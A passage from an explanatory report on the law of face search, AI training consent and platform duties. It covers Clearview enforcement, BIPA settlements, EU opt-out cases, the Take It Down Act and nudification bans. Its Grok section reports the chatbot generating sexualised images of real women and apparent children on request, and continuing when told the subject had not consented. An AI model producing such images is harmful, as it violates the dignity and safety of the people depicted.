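The Dutch regulator has few ways to force Clearview to comply. Its spokesperson said in Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) that all of Clearview's servers are outside the EU, so the regulator can't switch them off. The regulator also can't make internet providers block the website, and a block would achieve little because customers can run searches in other ways. The regulator then considered pursuing the people in charge, as the title of Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* indicates.

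noyb is trying this in Austria, where some GDPR violations are also crimes. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A conviction could mean prison, and the managers would have most to fear if they travelled to Europe. But a complaint is only a request to prosecutors, and The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) points out that any precedent depends on their accepting it.

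Vlačihová calls the Clearview case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says it is not going well. For Clearview, at least, this is hard to dispute, because its database grew about twentyfold even though the regulators won on the law every time.

### The British appeal

The United Kingdom is the only European country where Clearview has challenged its fine in court. The Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, fined the company and issued an enforcement notice in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies.

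A higher tribunal reversed this in October 2025. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025) held that serving foreign states does not exempt a private company from the law. It also gave a broad meaning to "behavioural monitoring", the activity that brings a foreign company within the GDPR. This can include automatically collecting and sorting data that somebody may later use to profile a person, even if no human is watching. A company is also covered if its work is related to its clients' monitoring.

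This reasoning applies well to face search. The woman from the running club is at risk even if nobody at Clearview takes an interest in her, because the harm comes from keeping her face available to whoever searches next.

Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), the company denies that it monitors behaviour and says a deletion order could end its business. If so, the order threatens it far more than the £7.5 million fine. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the grounds of appeal, based on the court filing of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. The charity says Clearview loses outright if the judges find that it monitors people itself.

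The judgment still appears to be pending, and a win for the regulator would not settle the case. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) says the case must go back to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the fine and the notice were justified. More than four years after the fine, the courts have considered only whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

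### A share of the company

American plaintiffs have changed Clearview's practices more. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company under BIPA and settled in May 2022. Under the settlement, a permanent court order bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and the company had to let Illinois residents opt out. According to *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), its only customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors.

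That opinion concerns a second group of lawsuits, brought for everyone in the United States whose face is or was in the database. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the settlement gave the class the value of 23% of the company if it was sold or listed on the stock market. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or, by the end of September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the deal's approval. The lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million, enough to pay the Illinois minimum of $1,000 to fewer than 52,000 people.

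The deal did not restrict Clearview's business any further. None of the eight original class representatives would accept it, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that the deal made class members endorse the activity they had sued over, since they would earn more if Clearview grew. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of states also objected and wanted at least a nationwide opt-out.

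A federal appeals court threw out the approval in July 2026, but for the narrower reason that nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who were to get one share of the fund. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The judges had no fundamental objection to the stake or to the lack of restrictions. A retired judge who had mediated the talks said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions, so the likely alternative was bankruptcy, with little or nothing for the class. Hamilton also noted that the objectors had named no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate.

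The case has gone back to the lower court, and after six years the class has no approved settlement. Clearview extended its opt-out to some other states, or stopped doing business in them, when their new privacy laws required it. But an opt-out is weaker than the Illinois rule because it protects only people who know Clearview exists and apply.

### Facebook and its successor

Illinois users sued Facebook under the same law in 2015 over Tag Suggestions, a feature that scanned uploaded photos and suggested names for the faces, using a stored template for each person. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement. Google later settled a BIPA case for $100 million, and TikTok settled a privacy case for $92 million. These companies have offices, advertisers and bank accounts in the United States, so they can't ignore an American court the way Clearview has ignored the French regulator.

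In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would close its face-recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, most of whom lived outside Illinois. No cloaking tool has removed that many people from a face-recognition system. Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the Illinois lawsuit was probably only one of its reasons.

Facebook could still compute new templates after the deletion, because the photos stayed on the site. In October 2024 its parent company, Meta, began testing face recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' pictures and to help people who are locked out of their accounts. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. These uses are much narrower than naming everyone in a photo, but the New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a feature for its smart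 glasses that would identify people the wearer looks at.

### Police, private searches and smart glasses

BIPA does not apply to state or local government agencies in Illinois, or to contractors while working for them. Clearview's retreat to government customers therefore moved it towards the part of the market that the act does not cover. Its government business continues, and Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six face-recognition accounts for missing-person investigations.

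In the EU, a separate law lets the police process biometric data when strictly necessary. The AI Act's scraping ban has no general exception for police, but the Act does not cover national security. Secret use is hard to detect. A spokesperson for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom told Computable that she suspected the police were still using Clearview, though she had no firm evidence.

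Clearview won't sell to the man on the train, but PimEyes will. The site's operator needs a legal basis for scanning the woman's face, and the AI Act's ban should cover a service that Europeans can use. The law is harder to apply to the man himself. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, though his search may not qualify, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that even a home security camera falls outside the exemption if it films the street. Even if the GDPR applies to him, a regulator is unlikely to learn about a single search.

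Smart glasses make such searches quicker and less noticeable. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to PimEyes and other online databases, and showed that they could learn strangers' names and addresses within minutes of looking at them. The students, not Meta, built the feature, and they did not release it. Under the Illinois rule, an app like this would need a written release from every passer-by, which would in practice ban it. But a passer-by who doesn't know about the scan can't sue over it, and if she did find out, she would have to work out whether the wearer, the app or the search site was to blame. The EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, has issued a statement on the problems smart glasses raise.

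### Useful services and windfalls

Critics object that strict consent rules prevent good uses along with bad ones, such as identifying a missing person who can't give consent. The trial judge in the American class action worried about surveillance and racial inequity, but noted that Clearview's database had helped to solve crimes and free wrongly accused people. When Facebook deleted its templates, it stopped telling blind users which of their friends were in a photo.

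Consent rules can handle the Facebook example fairly well, because the service could have asked those friends for permission and named only the ones who agreed. They don't work well for police searches, because a database of volunteers would rarely contain the suspect or the victim. Legislators could allow such searches for serious crimes, with a judge's approval, and still forbid private companies from indexing everyone in advance. The searches would then have to use official records such as mugshots or driving licences, so they would miss people who appear only on the open web. Supporters of consent rules have to accept that some cases will go unsolved.

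The other complaint is that BIPA enriches plaintiffs who suffered no real harm. Clay's possible $7.5 million for using a fingerprint scanner was a strong example, but the 2024 amendment limited him to a single recovery. Class members also usually get far less than the act allows. The judge who approved Facebook's settlement expected claimants to receive at least $345 each, about a third of the minimum for one negligent violation.

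The amended act can still deter a large company, since scanning a million people without permission could cost it at least $1 billion. It is still harsh on small companies too. An employer who scans 200 workers' fingerprints without the right form could owe between $200,000 and $1 million, even if nobody misused the data. A lower fixed sum for small employers would reduce that risk, but if the sum were too low, few lawyers would take a case against a company like Clearview.

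## Consent rules for training on works and posts

Illinois's biometric law applies only when somebody measures a face, so it does little to restrict training a generator on paintings, blog posts or holiday photos. Copyright law protects the owner of a work, and data protection law the people a post or picture is about.

### Who has to act

Under an opt-in rule, the model builder has to ask the owner for permission, while under an opt-out rule, the owner has to know about AI training and object in a form that the builder's software recognises. Under a rule of free use, an objection has no legal effect, and owners who don't want their work used can only withhold it or rely on technical tools.

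All three rules control the copying of particular works. Copyright doesn't cover a style as such, so none of them would stop a model that could imitate Hollie Mengert's style without using her pictures.

### How the European opt-out works

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, copy it for text and data mining. The directive defines this broadly as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the owner has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for works published online. This opt-out is called a reservation. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of.

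EU countries have put Article 4(3) into national law in different ways. In Germany, a reservation for online works counts only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, while Lawenda found no requirement in the Slovak text about the reservation's form.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy and to identify and respect reservations of rights. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Copyright law normally applies only within a country's borders, so a company could try to avoid the directive by training its model in the United States. The Act's preamble says the duty applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained, but a preamble is not binding by itself.

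The duty won't apply to most lone imitators. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a finished model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Mengert's imitator used a rented processor for two and a half hours, which is far below that threshold, but the directive would still apply to any copying he did in the EU.

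A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the duty. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other widely used signals, and won't bypass paywalls or visit known piracy sites. They must also name a contact for complaints and try to prevent outputs that infringe copyright. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. Lawenda notes that following the code doesn't prove compliance with copyright law, and that reservations in other suitable forms remain valid.

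It is still unclear which other forms are suitable. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of accepted protocols, but it had not published the list by October 2026. Wham (2026) warns in *Copyright & AI*, an article for an industry-backed website, that compulsory but ineffective opt-out mechanisms would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive.

Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can punish a company for having no system to detect reservations, but the Act's preamble says it should not check training data work by work. An artist who thinks a company ignored her reservation will therefore probably have to sue under copyright law.

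### The photographer and the dataset

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, was the first to test the opt-out in a German court. In 2021 LAION, the non-profit association behind the dataset of the same name, downloaded one of his photos from a picture agency's website. LAION used software to check whether the photo matched its caption, then published the link and caption among 5.85 billion others. The agency's terms prohibited visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like to access the website".

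Kneschke lost in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, but the two Hamburg courts disagreed about the agency's terms. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the lower court relied on the research exception and remarked that a reservation in ordinary language was generally enough. The appeal court held that the general mining exception also applied and that the agency's reservation was invalid.

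The appeal court attributed the agency's statement to Kneschke because he had used the agency to market his pictures (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). An artist could use this to argue that a portfolio site's default opt-out counts as her own. But a company that only stores her pictures has a weaker connection to her than an agency that sells them.

The statement failed because it was not machine-readable. According to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a summary of the judgment, the statement didn't mention text and data mining, so software would have had to infer from the wording that mining was forbidden. The court did not believe software could do this in 2021. heise online's *AI Training* adds that the owner is responsible for providing a machine-readable reservation, and whoever does the mining has to prove they respected it.

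The date matters because today's language models can easily read a website's terms. A company that sells such a model would struggle to argue in 2026 that no machine could understand the agency's sentence. If courts accept that a machine can understand it, the sentence could become a valid reservation without being reworded. Lawenda found that statements in ordinary language with no machine-readable signal made up less than 5% of opt-outs in each of the five countries studied. Few sites would therefore benefit, but one sentence on a picture agency's site can cover millions of photos.

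Kneschke would have lost even with a perfect robots.txt file, because the court also accepted LAION's research defence. The defence applied even though companies could use the free dataset, since no company had a decisive influence over LAION. The ruling weakens the opt-out but doesn't remove it, because a company that follows the dataset's links to download the photos still has to respect any valid reservation it finds.

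Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge confirmed that LAION had made a copy, leaving the question of whether an exception allowed it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining, as Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reported. The judges may refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which would delay the outcome. Their decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

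### Does the exception cover training?

The Hamburg appeal court ruled on assembling a dataset but left open whether the exception also covers training a generator on it. A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled that it does not, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the court's headnotes on Gesetze Bayern (2025), the exception covers copies made to build the training data but not those made while training the model. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

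The Court of Justice could settle the question in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian web publisher says Google trained its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, disagreed with the Munich court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his opinion that the mining exception generally permits training.

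However, Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, recommends that the judges not answer the training questions, because there is no evidence that Google trained on these articles. He says some of his views on those questions are provisional. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are still deliberating. If they follow his advice, Europe could get its first judgment on generative AI without a binding answer about training.

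Szpunar is more favourable to publishers where a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question. He thinks this can infringe the publisher's rights, depending on whether the chatbot got around an effective barrier such as a paywall, and whether its answer repeats the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Repeating the facts alone is allowed. His approach would give a technical barrier legal force that a mere request may lack. However, the right in question belongs to press publishers, so an illustrator would need to rely on ordinary copyright.

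Courts have also disagreed about robots.txt. According to Lawenda, a Budapest appeal court treated it as a valid machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. In a case about a news monitoring service, an Amsterdam court ruled that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. In Lawenda's study, between 20% and 42% of the sites that opted out by naming crawlers listed only one company's crawlers. If other courts follow the Amsterdam court, those sites' opt-outs may not be valid against any other company.

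### Public posts on Facebook and Instagram

Most people who post a birthday photo don't think of themselves as copyright owners, and the GDPR may be more useful to them. It lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests don't outweigh. Article 21 gives the person a right to object for reasons related to their particular situation. The company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

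Meta relied on this rule to train its AI models. It postponed its plans in 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, but announced in April 2025 that it would start using adults' public posts and comments on 27 May. It sent European users notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. Users who wanted to keep old posts out had to notice the message and submit the form before training began, or make the posts private. Meta promised to honour every objection, which Article 21 does not require.

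Even if a person objected, Meta could still train on pictures of them that somebody else had posted publicly. People who no longer checked an old account might also have missed the notice while their posts remained public.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to start. After a preliminary review, it held that training was a legitimate interest, that Meta needed large amounts of data which it could not reliably anonymise, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It accepted that the data could include sensitive information and details about children and other third parties. But it thought Meta had reduced the harm by using only public posts, removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses,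 and letting people object.

The court therefore treated the opt-out as one reason Meta did not need consent. That reasoning depends on the notice reaching people, because somebody who never learns about the objection form cannot use it.

Meta began training as planned. Hamburg's data protection regulator dropped its plan for an emergency order against the company, and in August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's request for an injunction because the matter was no longer urgent. Neither outcome settled whether the training was lawful. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object.

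Other companies scrape posts from sites they don't run and have no way to notify the people who wrote them. In the summer of 2026 the EDPB published guidelines on scraping for generative AI. Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects that the guidelines turn robots.txt, an old and rudimentary standard, into a legal barrier. Zyte sells scraping services, but it has a point that a file controlled by a website's owner is a poor record of what the people posting there want.

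### Britain, Japan and an Indian proposal

Other countries assign the burden differently. The United States, for example, has no special rule for data mining, so its courts decide whether training counts as fair use.

| Place | Commercial training on published works | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed unless the owner has opted out | Yes, except for scientific research |
| UK | Generally needs permission | Yes, by saying nothing |
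| Japan | Generally free | Usually not |
| India (2025 proposal) | Allowed in return for payment | No |

In 2024 the British government proposed an opt-out rule similar to the EU's. Only 3% of those who answered the main questionnaire supported it, while 88% wanted to require companies to get a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out, but it did not choose another option. The existing law therefore remains, with an exception for non-commercial research. The law's terms are strict, but companies can easily avoid them by training abroad. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, during a London trial in 2025 because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK.

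Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows people to copy works for data analysis, including for profit, as long as their purpose isn't to enjoy the works' expression. Owners can't simply opt out, but the exception doesn't apply where the copying would unreasonably harm their interests. Under official guidance from 2024, someone who fine-tunes a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works may also fall outside the exception. The rule could therefore be stricter on a person who fine-tunes a model on one illustrator's work than on a company that trains a model on many people's works. The illustrator would still have to show that the person meant to reproduce her expression and not only her style.

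In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI companies train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners couldn't refuse. Companies that earned money from their models would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Creators would have to register their works to be paid, but they wouldn't need to find out which company had used them.

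The payments might be small. Suppose a company with revenue of $10 billion a year pays 1% of it, or $100 million, for a training set of five billion pictures. Each picture earns two cents, so an illustrator with 500 pictures gets $10 a year. A formula that paid more for professional work would help her, but someone would have to decide what counts as professional. The licence also wouldn't satisfy artists like Mengert, who said she would have refused permission.

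A less drastic scheme could give creators a right to payment that they can't sign away. Belgium has done this for authors and performers whose work appears on streaming and sharing platforms. They can claim payment from the platform even after assigning their rights to a producer, and collecting societies, which gather and distribute royalties, make the claim for them. *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports his view that EU law allows this in principle, but that some of Belgium's detailed rules go too far. The Belgian law isn't about AI training, but a similar right could help illustrators whose clients own their pictures.

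### The case against each kind of consent

An opt-out rule depends on owners knowing about it, but most of the artists in the survey described earlier had never heard of robots.txt. Reserving rights also doesn't make earlier copies unlawful or remove what a trained model has already learned.

Supporters reply that an opt-out lets owners bargain, since they can withhold their work until somebody pays. This works for large news publishers, some of which have signed licensing deals, but it is doubtful for smaller ones. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion on Google, 18 of them unsourced. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. An illustrator who depends on Google for clients has even less power to negotiate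 with it.

An opt-in rule protects people who have never heard of AI training, but asking everyone is expensive. At ten cents a request, contacting the owners of five billion pictures separately would cost $500 million before anyone received a fee. A rich company could buy access to a few huge collections instead, while a university or start-up might have to give up. Picture agencies and film studios would get most of the money because one contract with them covers millions of works. AI developers might also leave out small languages because there is less text to license in them.

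An opt-in rule doesn't guarantee a free choice. A portfolio site could include permission for AI training in its terms, and an artist who needs the site to find work might feel obliged to accept. To prevent this, the rule would have to require separate consent that she could refuse without losing her account.

Still, the burden of asking permission is a weak reason to let AI developers take everything for free. It better supports collective licensing, which replaces millions of requests with one, or an exception limited to research. The LAION case shows how hard it is to limit an exception to research, because a dataset made for research can be just as useful to a company.

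### Finding out what a model was trained on

All these rules except free use depend on knowing what builders copied. Otherwise, an artist can't tell whether a company respected her opt-out or owes her a fee. Kneschke could sue because LAION publishes its list of links. Like Company had difficulty with its complaint about training because nothing showed that Google had used its articles. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the law is easier to enforce against organisations that disclose their data than against those that don't.

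Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, providers list their main datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. ArtStation might appear on such a list, but the summary wouldn't show whose portfolios the company had used. An illustrator's own website would probably be too small to appear.

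Companies object that a full list of training data would reveal trade secrets, and a public catalogue of private people's photos could help someone misuse them. But secrecy can also hide harmful material. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University found links to child abuse images in LAION's dataset, which they could do only because the dataset was public. LAION withdrew it and later released a cleaned version.

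A private search service could avoid some of these problems. An artist would submit a picture or web address, and the company would have to say whether it appeared in the training data. An independent auditor would check the answers. The artist would still have to ask every company separately.

A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would shift the burden of proof to AI companies. If there were signs that a company had used a protected work, a court would presume that it had unless the company proved otherwise. An artist would still need some initial evidence, such as an output that closely resembles her work, but she would no longer need access to records that only the company has.

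## Duties on platforms and toolmakers

Rules on training data would have done little to protect the girls in the Pennsylvania case, because an image generator can make a fake nude from someone's photo even if its maker licensed every training picture. Legislators have therefore also placed duties on companies that supply such tools, host the images or help people find them.

### Where a duty can apply

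Suppose a boy wants a fake nude of a classmate. He finds a nudification app through a search engine or an advertisement, installs it from an app store and pays by card. The app sends her photo to an image model on a rented server, and he posts the result in a group chat. Any of the companies involved could interrupt this. The app could refuse the request, the store could reject the app, the card company could stop handling payments to the app, and the chat service could remove the picture.

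A duty on toolmakers can prevent harm because it applies before an abusive image exists. But the same model may also be used to retouch wedding photos, so a badly drafted rule can obstruct lawful work. A chat service can judge a particular picture, but by then many of the victim's classmates may have seen it. App stores and payment firms can cut off a tool without examining any pictures, though they may not know what it actually does.

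These duties apply even if the girl hasn't treated her photos in advance, but some apply only after she finds the fake and reports it.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. An image counts as intimate if it shows certain uncovered body parts or sexual activity, so the act does not cover a realistic fake of somebody in a bikini, even if it is humiliating.

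The removal duty applies to websites and apps that mainly carry material posted by the public. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* says these include messaging and gaming services as well as social media, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty.

A victim's request must include a signature and contact details, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, and state that she believes in good faith that it appeared without her consent. She can authorise someone else to send the request. She doesn't need a lawyer or have to know who made the image. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

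Enforcement began on 19 May 2026. The FTC had written to major platforms the week before, and Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the FTC had also sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Proving a breach should be easy, and much simpler than deciding whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* points out that the FTC can check whether a site has published a removal procedure, and that one complaint about an image still online after a valid request is enough to show a violation.

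By early December 2026, the FTC did not seem to have announced a case under the act or published figures on how often platforms meet the deadline. Its letters show that it is paying attention to the law, but not that victims are getting their pictures removed.

If a platform ignores a request, the victim can report it to the FTC after 48 hours (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Her report may help the agency build a case, but the act doesn't let her sue the platform for missing the deadline. She also has to send each platform a separate request and track each deadline, even if strangers repost the picture on 20 sites.

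### British and European platform duties

The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services to act before anyone complains. They must assess the risk that people will use them to share illegal content, including intimate images posted without consent, and take proportionate measures to prevent it. They must also remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

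In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a site, or make internet providers block it. These orders could affect a company that has no office in the UK and ignores fines, as Clearview has done elsewhere. The UK has also changed the law to require removal within 48 hours of a report, and Ofcom plans to consult on the detailed rules by the end of 2026.

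Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), every hosting service must let people report illegal content and deal with their reports promptly, though the law sets no specific deadline. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

These assessments are only useful if companies examine the right risks. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) studied X's three annual reports. None mentioned Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform, so they contained no plan for controlling its risks. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item".

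### Bans on nudification tools

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates services that carry other people's content, so it doesn't fit a website that only sends a fake nude back to the customer who ordered it. An amendment to the EU's AI Act fills this gap. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not supply AI systems in the EU that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The amendment also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

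The ban covers apps designed to undress people, but it can also apply to a general image editor. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that an editor is unlawful if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce such images and its provider has no reasonable safeguards. Suitable safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. The provider of a system meant to produce intimate images needs a reliable way to obtain and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

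The ban has limits similar to those of the Take It Down Act. It does not apply to cartoonish pictures or to realistic ones in which the intimate parts are covered.

Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They seemed to respond to the law mainly by asking customers to tick a box confirming that they had consent.

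Reporters then tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who didn't exist. None of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The ban protects only real people, so the test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law. But a site can't tell from a checkbox whether the person in the photo agreed. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need to see how the sites process uploads or test the sites with real photos donated for the purpose.

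The operators of such sites may be hard to reach, but the companies they depend on are not. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on firms including Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission used the DSA on the same day to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps.

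Other governments are also working on bans. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* described a British ban on nudification tools as forthcoming legislation. Minnesota passed its own law, which xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block in July. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick condemns the apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks it violates the constitutional right to free speech. The European text tries to avoid this problem with exceptions for consent, medical uses and unrealistic art.

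Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025. Its bill would amend copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. The imitation would not have to show nudity, so the right could cover a fake advertisement or a bikini picture. The bill was still a proposal in January 2026, with a planned start date of 31 March. The EU ban doesn't replace such national rights.

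The table compares the main American, British and EU laws.

| Law | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation | In force since May, apparently with no public FTC case |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Assess risks, prevent and remove illegal content | £18 million or 10% of revenue | X and two adult providers under investigation |
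| Digital Services Act (EU) | Act on notices; very large platforms must reduce wider risks | 6% of turnover | Grok investigation pending |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Keep nudification systems off the market or add safeguards | €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force since 2 December, with guidelines still in draft |

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person, and it would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

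Vergnolle describes these 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. However, the group counted sexualised images, including those of people in swimwear or underwear, so some may be legal.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. X first limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, and by 15 January it had told Ofcom that the account could no longer create intimate images of people. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in the meantime. Public outrage and government pressure coincided, so it is hard to say which influenced X more.

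The changes did not fully solve the problem. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The investigations have moved far more slowly. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that Ofcom said in February it could not include xAI in its investigation, because the Online Safety Act limits its power over images created by standalone chatbots. It could examine only how X had dealt with the risk of such images spreading on its platform. Ofcom planned to test Grok from its own accounts in February and March.

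In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that nine months after opening the case, the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not reached even a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation, which also began in January, was still pending in early December. Both regulators have to give X time to respond, but a platform can profit from a feature for months before anyone rules on it.

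Some Grok users faced consequences sooner. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using it to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them.

Cloaking would probably have helped very few of the victims. They would have had to treat their photos before the trend began, and anyone with an untreated copy could still have uploaded it. Older cloaking tools rarely spoil Grok's edits. Mirage does much better, but it came out months after the scandal and works only if the service refuses pictures that look pornographic, which Grok was not doing reliably in January. When X restricted the Grok account, it protected people who had never heard of cloaking, but they did not control that protection and could not check how well it worked.

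### Fingerprints that platforms can share

StopNCII is a free service that lets victims take one action that affects many platforms. SWGfL, the British charity behind it, runs it for adults who have, or fear they will have, intimate images of themselves online. It works in four steps:

1. The victim selects the image on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device calculates a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of the picture.
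3. StopNCII receives the hash, but not the picture, and shares it with participating platforms.
4. The platforms compare it with the hashes of images people upload, and can block a match.

For photos, StopNCII uses a method called PDQ, which shrinks the picture and records its broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. To compare two hashes h and h′, a platform counts the positions where they differ:

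d(h, h′) = number of i for which hᵢ ≠ h′ᵢ.

The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions on average, and a common rule is to treat a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. Under this rule, a platform would still recognise a picture if compression changed 10 positions, but not if heavy cropping changed 90.

Unlike a cloak, a hash doesn't alter the original photo, and it can still help after an image has leaked. A woman whose former partner threatens to publish a real picture can submit its hash before he posts anything. She also doesn't have to send a separate request to each participating platform.

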